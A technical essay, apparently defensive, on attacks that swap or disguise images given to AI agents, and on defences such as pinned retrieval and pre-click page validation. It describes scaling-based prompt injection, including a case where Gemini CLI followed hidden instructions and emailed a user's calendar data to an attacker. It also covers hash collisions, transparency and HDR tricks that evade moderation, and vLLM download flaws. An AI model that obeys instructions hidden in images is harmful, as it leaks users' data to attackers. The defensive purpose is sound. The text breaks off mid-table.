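Perceptual hashes are meant to be nearly the same for images that look the same. Software treats two images as a match if their hashes are similar enough. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, Meta's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash are well-known examples, designed mainly to find copies of known illegal images.

*PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) found that the perceptual hash PDQ had "near perfect" performance on resized or converted images but did much worse on rotated or cropped ones. A perceptual hash would therefore accept many harmlessly re-encoded images that a byte hash rejects.

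This tolerance is dangerous for invoices even without a clever attack. Changing one digit of an account number alters very few pixels, so a hash designed to tolerate small changes may well stay the same.

An attacker can also alter one image until it has the same hash as a very different one, which is called a targeted second-preimage attack. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) distinguishes this from detection avoidance, in which someone alters a banned image so that it no longer matches the stored hash. Image substitution requires a match, so research on detection avoidance has little bearing on it.

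*Squint Hard Enough*, from 2023, presents efficient second-preimage attacks on PhotoDNA and PDQ. *Atkscopes*, a 2025 paper, describes one method that can either avoid or cause a match in PhotoDNA, PDQ, NeuralHash and pHash. In 2026, *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* reported exact collisions in NeuralHash, meaning different images with identical hashes. It also reported near-collisions in PhotoDNA after 2¹⁴·⁶ to 2¹⁷ evaluations (about 25,000 to 131,000), depending on how similar the hashes had to be. An ordinary computer can easily do this many evaluations.

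*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash fairly robust against attempts to avoid a match or reconstruct an image from its hash, but an attacker swapping an invoice doesn't need to do either.

The same limitation applies to *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight perceptual hashes against attackers who knew exactly how the hashes worked. These attackers avoided a match 98.6 percent of the time on average. The paper's defence reduced this to 11.8 percent by subtly altering each image before publication and comparing many slightly noisy copies instead of one pair. The paper measured how often unrelated images matched by accident, but did not test attackers who try to force a match.

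In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues trained a perceptual hash to try to prove how it behaves under attack. Such proofs cover changes up to a fixed size. An attacker who swaps an image that nobody will look at has no reason to keep the change small, so these proofs are of limited use against substitution.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) suggests longer hashes and human review to deal with false matches. Human review could work for an agent if a person compares the two actual pictures, but then the person, not the hash, decides whether the agent may use the new one. A perceptual hash can still help staff sort mismatches after a byte hash check has rejected an image, but it should not be the reason for accepting an unchecked copy.

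### How often an exact hash rejects a harmless image

Requiring an exact byte hash match can reject many harmless images. Carlini and colleagues had 2018 copies of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, made when the dataset was new. In 2023, they downloaded the images again from the same addresses. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. The rest had changed, for example because a site had resized or re-encoded them. A program that required exact matches would have rejected 62 percent of the images it could still download.

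Those downloads were five years apart, but an agent may use an image minutes after the check. If images changed at a steady rate, the same figures would imply that about four in a million change in any ten minutes, and a company could easily tolerate that many false alarms.

The rate may not be steady, however. Carlini and colleagues also compared LAION-400M, a set of about 408 million images, at three dates. They did not have the original files, so they compared embeddings, the lists of numbers an image model uses to summarise a picture. They counted an image as modified if its embedding had shifted slightly. By this measure, 175 million images changed between November 2021 and April 2022. By August 2022 the total had risen by only 8 million, to 183 million.

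If images had kept changing at the initial rate, the increase over those last four months would have been well over 100 million. Much of the early difference therefore probably came from differences in how the researchers and the dataset's makers downloaded or processed the images, rather than from changes to the images. Such mismatches can appear immediately, for example when a server sends two clients different file formats.

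Four in a million is therefore only a rough estimate for two downloads by identical clients. Nobody seems to have measured the rate when a moderation service and an agent download the same image minutes apart. A company can measure it on its own images by having both clients download each one and counting how many hashes differ.

False alarms are also less of a problem for an agent than for someone building a dataset. Someone building a dataset who discards 62 percent of the images loses most of the data. An agent's software can send the new copy to the moderation model and, if it passes, use that same copy. A false alarm then adds only one check and a short delay.

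### Hashes that nobody compares

Publishing a hash gives no protection if the download software doesn't check it. Two of the older datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with cryptographic hashes but no official download program. For each dataset, they found that only one of the six most popular download scripts could verify the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so by default, while the PubFig script required the user to run a separate verification program.

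After the researchers contacted the datasets' maintainers, six datasets, among them LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, began to include SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset, a popular download program, that compares the hashes. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

The people who wrote those scripts had little reason to add a comparison, because a script without one works until somebody swaps an image. Agent developers are in the same position. A hash in an optional field or a log is likely to go unused, so the software should refuse to pass on an image until it has checked the image against its hash.

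### Text that appears when an image shrinks

Even if the check and the model are given identical files, the model may process a different picture from the one that was checked, because AI systems often shrink large images before giving them to a model. Trail of Bits showed in August 2025 that shrinking an image can reveal instructions that are invisible at full size.

In the main demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The model read a smaller version of the image, which the program did not show to the user. That version contained instructions, and the agent followed them by sending data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. The agent did not ask for confirmation because the default configuration for Zapier, the service connecting it to the calendar and email, approved every tool call automatically.

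The researchers also made the attack work on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface, Gemini's API (through a separate command-line tool), Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an agent from another company. Vertex AI Studio was especially misleading because it displayed the full-size image while the model read the smaller one.

The attack works because shrinking an image discards some of its information. Suppose software shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, keeps one pixel from each block of 16. Someone who controls only those pixels, about 6 percent of the total, controls the entire small image. At full size, those pixels may look like faint specks.

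Other methods blend neighbouring pixels, often weighting some more heavily than others. Bicubic scaling, for example, calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones. Trail of Bits adjusted the most heavily weighted pixels in dark parts of a picture. When the software shrank the picture, the dark background turned red and black writing stood out against it.

The attack has to suit the victim's software, because image libraries shrink pictures in slightly different ways. The researchers sent each system test images, such as chequerboards and concentric circles, to work out how it shrank them. An outsider can do the same with any public service.

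*Chameleon* (2025) automates part of this work by repeatedly adjusting an image in response to the target model's answers. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.1 percent for images without these adjustments.

A later study found much less danger when the attacker could not tailor the image to the system. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated 300 textured scenes with hidden text and tested them on four commercial models without adjusting the images to the models' answers. They counted an image as a success if the model failed to read the text at 512 by 512 pixels but read it after they shrank the image.

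| Size after shrinking | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 by 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 by 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 by 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 by 336 | 5.60% |

The highest figure requires software to discard more than 98 percent of the pixels, which would make an ordinary invoice unreadable. Agents also did not always obey the text they read. When Zhao and colleagues put the images on web pages, the images changed the agents' behaviour in only about 4 percent of cases.

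The researchers' detector, ScaleGuard, looks for images whose meaning changes with size. It reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4 to 24.3 percent, and from 42.5 to 15 percent when the attacker had one round to adapt to it. It rejected none of the matched harmless images. The detector is useful, but checking the image after shrinking it removes the need to predict what shrinking will reveal.

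Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of the images users can upload instead of shrinking them. If a system must transform an image, it should show the user the version the model will read, even in a command-line tool. The researchers advise against relying on a supposedly safer scaling method. Their strongest recommendation is to require explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. Confirmation also protects against images that were malicious from the start, but the person confirming has to see what the action will do.

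Shrinking can also remove a difference between two images. If software averages each pair of neighbouring pixels, a pair with brightness 100 and 100 gives the same result as a pair with 80 and 120. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, used this effect to make pairs of images with visibly different content that were bit-for-bit identical by the time they reached the model. Their method could produce such pairs for 17 of the 20 configurations of image-processing software they examined.

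A person viewing the full-size picture may therefore approve it because of a detail that the model never receives. The two images would have different byte hashes but the same hash of the model's input. The input hash better predicts what the agent will do, because the model cannot respond to a difference it does not receive.

### Files that contain more than one picture

Some image formats store transparency, which determines how much of the background shows through each pixel. Software that discards the transparency may get a different picture from software that applies it. In February 2024, Google's Gemini described a mushroom cloud in a file that showed people a satellite view of a motorway. *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024) reports that this kind of attack succeeded against sixteen vision systems. It worked only in greyscale, and the hidden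 and visible pictures needed roughly matching areas of light and dark.

Shen and colleagues repeated a version of the attack to compare it with their own, using the 100 sexual images they had used to test moderation services. They used transparency to hide each one behind a harmless picture. People would still see the sexual image, and so would software that applied the transparency.

| Company | Images its moderation service flagged | Images its model flagged |
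|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0% | 100% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Google | 0% | 100% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Alibaba | 0% | 100% (Qwen3.8-Max) |

The moderation services probably discarded the files' transparency, while the software that processed images for the models applied it. If a developer had sent one of these files to OpenAI's moderation service and then to its main model, a byte comparison would have shown that the two copies were identical, even though the two systems processed different pictures. The test used sexual images, but written instructions hidden in the same way would probably also reach the model without appearing in the picture the moderation service checked.

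Software that applies transparency also needs a background colour, which vLLM lets developers set. Black text on a transparent background is easy to read over white and invisible over black, so if a check and a model use different background colours, the text can be visible in only one of their inputs.

Transparency in video has the same weakness. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) shows frames that looked normal to people, but Gemini 2.0 received different content after the software removed the transparency. Animated images create a simpler problem because one file contains several pictures. A check that examines only the first frame will miss a later frame that the model receives.

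Shen and colleagues' own attack uses high dynamic range (HDR) photos, which look brighter and more detailed on suitable screens. An HDR file contains an ordinary picture and a gain map, a second layer that sets how much to brighten or darken each pixel. Normally the picture shows the same scene with or without the gain map applied. The researchers calculated gain maps that turned one picture into a completely different one. Most AI software used only the ordinary picture.

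The researchers detected such files by comparing the two versions while allowing for normal differences in brightness. Their detector caught all 600 malicious files and wrongly flagged one of 134 real phone photos. When they altered text to evade the detector, one of 100 attempts succeeded.

Some of the agents in the study also detected the trick. DeepSeek's agent resisted 82 of 120 attempts to make it publish a harmful image, partly by inspecting the files' metadata, but it averaged 7.8 minutes per task, compared with about a minute for the other agents. Claude Code found the hidden picture in two cases after identifying the file as unusually large.

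Rotation is a more ordinary source of disagreement. Cameras often save a photo sideways and record the correct orientation in the metadata. Software that ignores this metadata receives a sideways picture, and a detector that reads upright text well may miss text on its side. Simple alterations can also change moderation verdicts. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) reports that inverting an image's colours changed Amazon's verdict from unsafe to safe for 44 percent of the pornographic images it had flagged.

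Some programs can't open image files that others can. *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders* (2026) tested twelve decoders on 276 WhatsApp photos with an unusual internal structure and one JPEG with four colour components instead of three. One decoder failed on every file, and only OpenCV, Pillow and simplejpeg handled them all. This small test doesn't rank the decoders' general reliability, but it shows that a check may fail on a file the model's software can read. A system should reject the image when that happens, because nobody has checked it.

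### Checking the pixels that the model receives

The remedy in all these cases is to run the check on the pixels that the model will receive. A company that runs its own model can do this almost exactly. Its software decodes the file, picks a frame, applies the rotation and transparency, resizes the result, and gives the resulting pixels to both the check and the model. If the software needs a hash, it should calculate it from these pixels, together with their dimensions and colour format.

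If the software checks the image before shrinking it, shrinking may reveal text that was not visible during the check. Shrinking the image first means the check covers any text this reveals.

A company that uses a provider's model can't control how the provider's servers process an image, but it can send one that needs little processing. Its software can convert the original file to a single frame with no transparency, gain map or rotation metadata, and make it small enough that the provider doesn't need to shrink it. The company then sends this file as inline data to both the check and the model, so neither has to download anything.

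The plain image should be in a lossless format such as PNG. Saving it as a JPEG after the check would alter the pixels again, which is usually harmless, but the resulting image would be unchecked. vLLM's developers changed one encoding function's default from JPEG to PNG in version 0.15 to avoid this loss.

Sending the same file to the detector and the agent's model does not completely solve the problem, because the detector is often a model too and may shrink the image to its own input size. Small print that the agent's model reads easily may be illegible to the detector at a lower resolution. The company should therefore find out the detector's input size and, if necessary, give it the image in overlapping pieces at full resolution.

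## Pinned retrieval

Pinned retrieval is the simplest way to stop an attacker from swapping an image between two downloads. A single program downloads the image once, stores it, and gives the stored copy to everything that later needs it.

In the notation that defines the fault, the stored copy is

x = D(F(u, t₀, c₀))

where t₀ is the time of the only download, c₀ is the program that makes it, and D stands for decoding the file and converting it to a plain image. The check approves x and the model reads x. Nothing after t₀ depends on F, so the attacker gains nothing by changing what the address returns.

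### The procedure

When a message with an image address arrives, the retrieval program should work as follows.

1. Parse the address once. Split it into its scheme (such as https), host and path, refuse any scheme other than https, and pass the parsed result to the later steps in place of the original text.
2. Look up the host's name once and keep the IP addresses that come back.
3. Test all of these IP addresses. Refuse the image if any of them belongs to a private network, the program's own machine or a cloud metadata service.
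4. Connect to one of the tested IP addresses without looking up the name again.
5. If the reply is a redirect, start again at step 1 with the new address, and give up after a few redirects.
6. Stop the download if it exceeds a limit on size or time.
7. Decode the file once and convert it to the plain image that the model will receive.
8. Store this image under a new ID, with its cryptographic hash, where no other program can write.
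9. Run the check on the stored image.
10. Give only the stored image to the model, to any person who has to approve it, and to later turns and tools.

The procedure maintains one invariant, a condition that must hold throughout the task: after the check, no component contacts the origin for that image.

Steps 1 to 5 mainly protect the company's network, because they control which machine receives the request. A second name lookup at step 4 would allow DNS rebinding, as in LangChain. According to UnveilTech's *SSRF defense in depth*, software that connects to a stored IP address loses the host name it needs for encryption. Certificates normally name a domain, so the program has to supply the original name separately when it verifies the server. A developer who sees certificate errors may turn verification off, which would let someone on the network replace the image in transit.

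An IP address can also be written in several ways. *CWE-918*, a guide to preventing SSRF, recommends rejecting unusual forms such as hexadecimal, because a filter that compares text may not recognise an internal address in that form.

vLLM's *Security* guide gives some working limits for step 6. By default, vLLM stops a download at 256 megabytes, before the whole file is in memory. It also rejects images of more than about 179 million pixels before allocating memory for them, because a small compressed file can expand enormously. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch has about 8.7 million pixels, so a company that handles only invoices could set a much lower pixel limit.

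The store also needs protection. vLLM treats its cache directories as private and loads their contents without verifying them cryptographically. If another program can write to such a directory, the company has recreated the Unix fault, with a file instead of a web address. Recomputing the hash each time a component reads the image would detect a changed image, provided the other program cannot also change the stored hash.

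### How downloads escaped vLLM's controls

vLLM has a shared downloader called MediaConnector, and its developers have spent more than a year bringing every download under the same rules. The faults described here are all SSRF faults, and none of the advisories describes a swapped picture. But a pinning system depends on the same parts, and each gap would weaken it.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2011* describes CVE-2025-6242, which affected vLLM versions from 0.5.0 until the fix in 0.11.0. MediaConnector restricted which local files it would open but did not adequately restrict web addresses. In one scenario, an attacker makes vLLM send false memory-use figures to an internal management service, which could cause the system to add or remove servers wrongly. In response, the developers added an option for operators to list the domains vLLM may contact.

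The advisory argues against leaving this job to the software that coordinates the servers, because that software can't easily distinguish vLLM's own requests from those an attacker caused. A firewall meant to block second downloads would have the same problem. The invariant is easier to enforce if one small program does all the downloading and the firewall blocks outbound connections from everything else. OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021), a guide from a web security organisation, similarly recommends putting remote downloads in a separate network and denying internal traffic by default.

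In the code that Corgea reproduces, vLLM tests the host against the list of allowed domains only if the list has at least one entry. An operator who leaves the list empty to forbid downloads therefore allows them from every domain. This matters for pinning because, if an image address slips into a request to the model, vLLM will download the picture again after it has been checked.

Redirects can also bypass the list of allowed domains. vLLM's guide warns about this and suggests turning them off. In the code for a later advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* (2026), vLLM checks the host once and then passes the address to a download library, which follows redirects if a setting allows it. With redirects on, an allowed domain can forward the request to a machine that vLLM never checked, and a pinning system would then store a picture from an unapproved source. This is especially dangerous if the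 company skips some checks for images from trusted hosts, because an outsider's picture could be stored as trusted.

That advisory concerns CVE-2026-24779, which NVD's *CVE-2026-24779 Detail* dates to 27 January 2026. vLLM parsed the URL with one Python library to check the host and with another to make the request. The two libraries follow different specifications and interpret backslashes differently, so a URL could pass the check with an allowed host and then be fetched from another, without the attacker changing anything between the two steps. OSV rates the severity at 7.1 out of 10.

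Version 0.14.1 fixed this by checking the host with the same parser that the download library used. But vLLM also has an asynchronous download function, which used a third parser. OSV's *GHSA-v359-jj2v-j536* (2026) reported in March that backslashes could still get an address past the check. vLLM fixed this fault, CVE-2026-25960, in version 0.17.0. In the later code that Corgea reproduces, vLLM gives the download function the address as rebuilt by the checking parser instead of the original text. This is safer than keeping several parsers in agreement, although the download library still has to parse the rebuilt address.

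Parser disagreements would cause a different problem in a pinning system that uses addresses to check whether it already holds an approved copy. If one parser extracts a trusted host from an address and another extracts the attacker's, the system could store the attacker's image under the trusted host's name. Giving each download a new ID and retrieving the image by that ID avoids the problem.

OSV's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026), published on 17 August, describes the fault that would break pinning most directly. The code that prepares images and audio for one model, MiMo-V2-Omni, downloaded images itself instead of using MediaConnector, so the domain list did not apply. An attacker could also make it read any file that the vLLM process could open. The developers fixed the fault in version 0.26.0. Corgea describes a similar gap in vLLM's batch runner, which processes prepared lists of requests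 and used a separate download function that did not apply the domain list. According to vLLM's guide, the list now covers the batch runner as well.

A component with its own downloader can fetch the image again after the shared downloader has stored a copy and the check has approved it. The second download can return a different picture from the same public, permitted host, so better address tests wouldn't prevent the swap. The reliable fix is to give every component the image data and withhold the address, so that no component can download the image again.

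A company can test this by hosting an image on its own server, starting a task, and switching the server off after the first download. If the task fails, or a later request reaches the server's address, some component is still downloading the image separately. The test should cover every model and mode the company uses, because testing only one vLLM model would have missed the separate downloader used for another.

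### An invoice handled both ways

Suppose an agent receives the address of a scanned invoice. A moderation model checks the scan, a clerk looks at a preview, and the agent's model reads the scan on three turns before the agent pays. If the software passes the address along and the provider downloads the image for each request, as Google documents for Gemini, the origin server receives five requests. It receives three if the provider keeps its first copy, and one if the software uses pinning.

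Five downloads from the same URL can return five different pictures. These form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, and a difference within any pair can cause a problem.

| The two downloads that differ | Pairs by reference | What can go wrong | Pairs under pinning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation and a model turn | 3 | The model reads a scan that moderation never examined | 0 |
| Preview and a model turn | 3 | The clerk approves one invoice and the agent acts on another | 0 |
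| Two model turns | 3 | The agent judges one scan genuine and takes the account number from another | 0 |
| Moderation and preview | 1 | Each check covers a different scan | 0 |

Adding a second check helps less than one might expect. Suppose the origin cannot recognise any request and picks a harmless or malicious scan at random each time. It succeeds if both checks receive the harmless scan and at least one model turn receives the malicious one. The probability is

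(1/2)² × (1 − (1/2)³) = 7/32, or about 22 percent.

With one check and one turn, the attack had a 25 percent chance of success. The clerk's preview halves that chance, but the two extra turns bring it almost back to 25 percent. If the origin recognises each request, the attack succeeds every time in both cases.

With pinning, the malicious scan reaches either both checks and the model or none of them. Pinning reduces s to zero in the earlier formula for a two-image attack, s × a. The attacker must then get a single image past both checks, so the quality of the checks matters again.

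If the clerk opens the supplier's original message, the mail program or browser may download the scan separately, and the clerk may then approve a picture that differs from the stored copy. The approval screen should show the stored copy, and the software should accept approvals only from that screen.

A tool can also fetch the image from the origin again if the message text contains the image's address, because the model can copy that address into a tool call. To prevent this, the software should replace the address with the stored image's ID before the model reads the message, and image tools should accept only IDs.

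File IDs can also be unsafe if users can supply them. Anthropic's *Files API*, a guide to its file storage, tells developers never to accept file IDs from end users, because one user could then read a file that another had uploaded. A payment agent that accepts IDs from users could likewise read somebody else's approved invoice. The company running the agent should record which stored image belongs to which payment and keep users from accessing that record.

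### Providers that download for themselves

To keep the invariant, a company has to send the provider the stored copy, either as inline data or as an upload, instead of the original address. Inline data is easier to reason about but makes requests larger. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so a 1.5-megabyte scan becomes 2 megabytes. If every turn resends the scan, three turns send 6 megabytes and forty turns send 80. On Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic limits each image to 5 megabytes after encoding, or about 3.75 megabytes before it.

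Uploading the scan once avoids the repeated traffic, but it limits what the company can verify. Anthropic's reply to an upload contains the file's name, type, size and creation time, but no hash. Customers cannot download files they uploaded, so the company can't read the scan back to confirm that Anthropic still holds the approved version. It has to trust Anthropic's storage, which is reasonable when the threat is a dishonest supplier. The company should keep its own copy or hash of the scan if it might need evidence later.

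Some tools and services accept images only as web addresses. In that case, the company can put the stored copy on its own server and send that address. The service will then download the image, perhaps many times, from the company's server instead of the supplier's. The company should give each image its own address, for example one that contains the hash, and prevent anyone from overwriting the file. Because the service now gets its images from the company's server, that server needs the protection that the supplier's lacked.

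### What pinning costs

A company that receives 1,000 scans a day at 1.5 megabytes each and keeps them for 30 days needs 45 gigabytes of storage, which is cheap. Pinning also reduces the number of downloads in the invoice example from five to one, and the task can continue if the supplier's server goes down after that download.

Privacy is a more serious objection, because invoices contain names, addresses and bank details, and any stored copy can leak. Anthropic's file storage is not eligible for zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep a customer's data after answering. Anthropic divides an account into workspaces, and any key with access to a workspace can use every file in it. It therefore recommends a separate workspace for each customer of a shared application, and allows up to 100 per organisation by default. A company with strict retention rules may prefer inline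 data despite the larger requests.

Deleting the scan after the task reduces the risk, and the company can keep the hash. If the supplier and the company later disagree about what the invoice showed, the hash can confirm whether a file that either side produces is the one the agent used. The file can't be recovered from the hash if nobody kept a copy, so the deletion date should allow time for disputes.

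Pinning improves privacy by keeping the supplier from tracking who views the image. When the clerk's browser downloads the preview, the supplier's server receives the clerk's network address and can record when the clerk opened it. With a stored copy, the server receives only one request, from the company's retrieval program.

Copyright is probably not an obstacle for this agent, though it could be for others. Any program that displays or reads a remote picture makes at least a temporary copy, so pinning differs mainly in how long the copy lasts and who can view it. Keeping an invoice that a supplier sent for payment is ordinary bookkeeping. A shopping agent that built a permanent library of other sites' product photos would be harder to defend. The rules vary by country and purpose, so the cautious choice is to keep copies briefly and restrict who can view them.

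A stored copy can also become out of date. Keeping the old copy protects the company if the change is an attack, but some changes are legitimate, such as a supplier's correction to an invoice or an updated weather map. To get the current version, the software can fetch the address again and treat the result as a new image. It repeats all ten steps, assigns a new ID and discards any approval that applied only to the old copy. For a large payment, it could do this just before sending the money. If the scan has changed, it should hold the payment and show the clerk both versions. It should never replace the image behind an existing ID, because earlier approvals would then appear to cover the new image.

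### Stored copies, hashes and allowed hosts

A company could instead send a hash with the address, or limit downloads to a list of hosts. These measures protect against different things.

| Event | Stored copy | Hash sent with the address | List of allowed hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The origin's owner swaps the scan after the check | The model still reads the approved scan | The next downloader rejects the new scan if it compares hashes | The model reads the new scan if the host is on the list |
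| The origin re-encodes the scan | The task continues | The task stops until someone checks the new file | The model reads the new file unchecked |
| The origin deletes the scan | The task continues | The task stops | The task stops |
| The address leads to an internal machine | The retrieval program needs separate address tests | The request goes out before anyone can compare hashes | The downloader refuses if the list applies to every download |
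| The first scan is malicious | The checks have to catch it | The checks have to catch it | The checks have to catch it |

A list of allowed hosts is the weakest defence against substitution because it restricts where an image comes from without checking its content. vLLM's example list includes upload.wikimedia.org and github.com. Both serve files that the public uploads, and a user can often replace the file at an existing address.

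A hash offers as much protection as a stored copy if every program that downloads the image checks the image against the hash. This is realistic within one company's software. None of the image guides from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta describes a field for an expected hash, so the developer would need the provider to add one. A hash is more useful when two organisations each download a large public image and neither wants to store a copy for the other.

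The measures are easy to combine. A list of allowed hosts can restrict where the single download comes from, and a hash can protect the stored copy. If the company can use only one measure against substitution, it should store a copy, because that requires no changes by the origin or the provider.

### Do web standards cover images?

Web browsers can already check that a downloaded file has the expected content. With Subresource Integrity, a page's author writes a hash beside the address of a script, and the browser blocks the script if the downloaded file doesn't match the hash.

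W3C's *Subresource Integrity* (2026), a March draft of the standard, does not extend this protection to ordinary images. Its integrity attribute applies to the script element and to the link element, which loads style sheets among other things. According to a note in the draft, a future revision is likely to cover images, audio and video. A related header lets a site block scripts and style sheets that have no hash, but not images.

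As a partial exception, a page can use a link element to load an image early and attach a hash to it. WPT's *Subresource Integrity Check + preload + partial image rendering*, part of a test suite shared by browser makers, covers the case where an image element displays part of that image before the download finishes. The browser can't verify the hash until it has the complete file, so it may display unverified pixels, which an agent could read if it takes a screenshot at that moment.

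Even if the standard fully supported images, it would not be enough to protect agents, because the page's author chooses the hash and a malicious author can supply one that matches a malicious image. The standard also tells browsers to ignore hash types they don't support and load the file as if it had no hash. That makes sense for websites that have to work in old browsers, but agent software should reject an image whose hash it can't verify.

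HTTP has digest fields that do cover images. The sender of a reply uses them to include a hash of the content. The server calculates this hash itself, so a server that swaps the scan can send a correct hash of the new one. *RFC 9530* (Polli and Pardue), the standard for these fields, states that they are not a general protection against malicious tampering. Recipients may also ignore them. They are useful for detecting accidental damage, such as when an intermediary corrupts a file.

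The hashes in RFC 9530 can also differ for the same picture if only one reply is compressed in transit. Pardue and West (2026), in *HTTP Unencoded Digest*, propose a field that always gives the hash of the data before this compression. http.dev's *Unencoded-Digest* lists the proposal as approved and awaiting publication. The field makes hashes easier to compare but has the same security limits, because the origin still supplies the hash. In a discussion of how browsers should process the field, West (2025) called its contents "a server's assertions".

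Digital signatures could help an agent verify an image's source, which a plain hash cannot do. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* listed signature-based integrity as planned for version 141 of the desktop browser. The server signs the hash with a private key, and the recipient can require a signature from a key it already trusts. Someone who buys a supplier's lapsed domain would control the address but not the old key, so an agent that required the old key would reject their images. But the supplier could still sign two different invoices, and both signatures would be valid.

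## Live pages and screens that cannot be pinned

Suppose the supplier stops emailing scans and shows its invoices on a web portal instead. The agent opens each invoice in a browser and clicks "Approve". Its software takes a screenshot, the model spends several seconds choosing where to click, and the software clicks there.

The screenshot is already a stored copy, so the company can give the same one to an injection detector and to the model. But the click has to go to the live page, which may have changed while the model was working. Combining two tools into one doesn't help, because the gap between screenshot and click falls within a single step.

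### When the same click means something else

Jiang and colleagues give an exact condition for this fault. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent observes it and s_u its state when the action arrives. Let Bind(a, s) be the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The agent is vulnerable when

s_c ≠ s_u ∧ Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

where ∧ means "and". A ticking clock changes the page's state but not what a click on "Approve" refers to, so it does no harm. If a pop-up covers the button, the same screen coordinates refer to a button in the pop-up, and both halves of the condition hold.

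Bind has to cover what the agent relied on as well as the button. In one of their examples, a ticket's price rises from $500 to $700 while the agent is planning to buy it for at most $600. The click still lands on the intended button, so the example fits the condition only if Bind includes the price. Read this way, the condition also covers pictures. If the portal replaces the invoice after the screenshot, "Approve" refers to a different invoice even though the button has not moved.

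The attacker in this study controls a website that the agent visits, including its scripts, but not the agent or the browser. Such an attacker has little need for a race condition to misdirect a click, because they already decide what every button on the page does. Timing matters more to an attacker who controls only part of a page, such as an advertiser, or whose page has to look honest when checked.

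### Ten agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark called DynWeb from nine synthetic pages, which change on a fixed schedule, and five real websites. Each case has an instruction for the agent and a rule for judging the result.

| What changes | Synthetic pages | Real websites |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers a link; a set of advertisements rotates; a late advertisement pushes a product down | Rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon |
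| Data | A ticket price, a share price, the number of items left and an auction bid | Apple's share price on Yahoo Finance, Bitcoin's price on CoinMarketCap and a shared document in Google Sheets |
| Validity | A one-time password and a CAPTCHA expire | None |

Of the ten open-source agents tested, seven failed all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed the five layout cases and failed the remaining nine. In total, the agents failed 125 of 140 agent-case combinations.

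Rashidi says the race is exploitable on "many real websites", but the study tested only five. The two price cases on real sites are also weak evidence of danger. In both, the agent fails if it reports a price that has since changed, which a person reading out a live price a few seconds late would also do.

The layout results depend on how an agent clicks. The three agents that passed identify the target in the page's code and click that element wherever it is. If the element is gone, the action usually fails instead of hitting something else. The other seven click at screen coordinates, so they click whatever now occupies that spot. Midscene, one of the seven, also reads the page's structure, but this doesn't help because it still clicks at coordinates.

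Clicking by element doesn't protect against changes in data or validity. For example, the price beside a "Buy" button can rise while the button stays in the same place.

### The rotating advertisement

A carousel, which shows several advertisements in turn in the same place, is the case most like an image swap. Suppose the user asks the agent to open advertisement A, which is showing when the software takes the screenshot. If the page replaces A with B while the model is working, a click at the same coordinates opens B. The front pages of eBay and Amazon routinely rotate advertisements this way, without any attacker.

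In an ordinary image substitution attack, the model reads the new picture and may follow instructions in it. Here the model has read only advertisement A when it issues the click, and the harm comes from the click landing on B. Any instructions on B can affect only later actions, because the model can't read them until the next screenshot.

The agents that clicked by element probably passed because these carousels keep each advertisement as a separate element with its own link. A site could instead use one element and change its picture and link for each advertisement. The agent would then click the element it intended and still open the wrong advertisement.

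### Checking the page just before the click

Jiang and colleagues propose pre-execution validation, a defence that checks immediately before the software carries out an action whether the page still matches what the agent saw. It uses two monitoring functions built into web browsers.

1. When the software captures the page for the model, it starts both monitors.
2. One records elements that appear or disappear, changes to text, and changes to selected attributes, including the addresses of links and pictures. The other records changes in the size of visible elements.
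3. The model chooses an action while the monitors run.
4. The software reads the records. If they are empty, it carries out the action. If not, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

The researchers added this validation to OpenAI's sample computer-use agent, one of the seven that had failed every case. They ran each case ten times and counted it as a failure if the attack worked even once. The failure rate fell from 100 percent to zero. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's prompt made no measurable difference, because the model still receives only the old screenshot. Validation added less than 0.05 seconds per step, compared with 5 to 15 seconds for the model's reasoning.

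This result measures only blocked attacks, so software that cancelled every action and never finished a task would score just as well. Yahoo Finance updates its share prices every few seconds, so an agent that plans for ten seconds on that page would nearly always find a change in the records and would rarely be able to act.

The monitors cover a frame, which is a page embedded in another page, only if it comes from the same site as the page that contains it. Advertisements often arrive in frames from another company's site, so an advertiser could probably change the picture inside one without leaving any record, as long as the frame itself stayed the same.

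### Attacks from other windows

An agent that operates a whole desktop must also handle changes outside the browser. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* measured the time between screenshot and action on ten tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. It averaged 6.51 seconds, with individual tasks ranging from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

The attacker is a program running under the user's own account. With that access, it could often read the user's files or click buttons itself, so it may be able to do damage without the agent. The study tested three attacks, each starting one second after the screenshot.

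| Attack | Clicks misdirected without the defence | Trials in which the defence cancelled the action |
|---|---|---|
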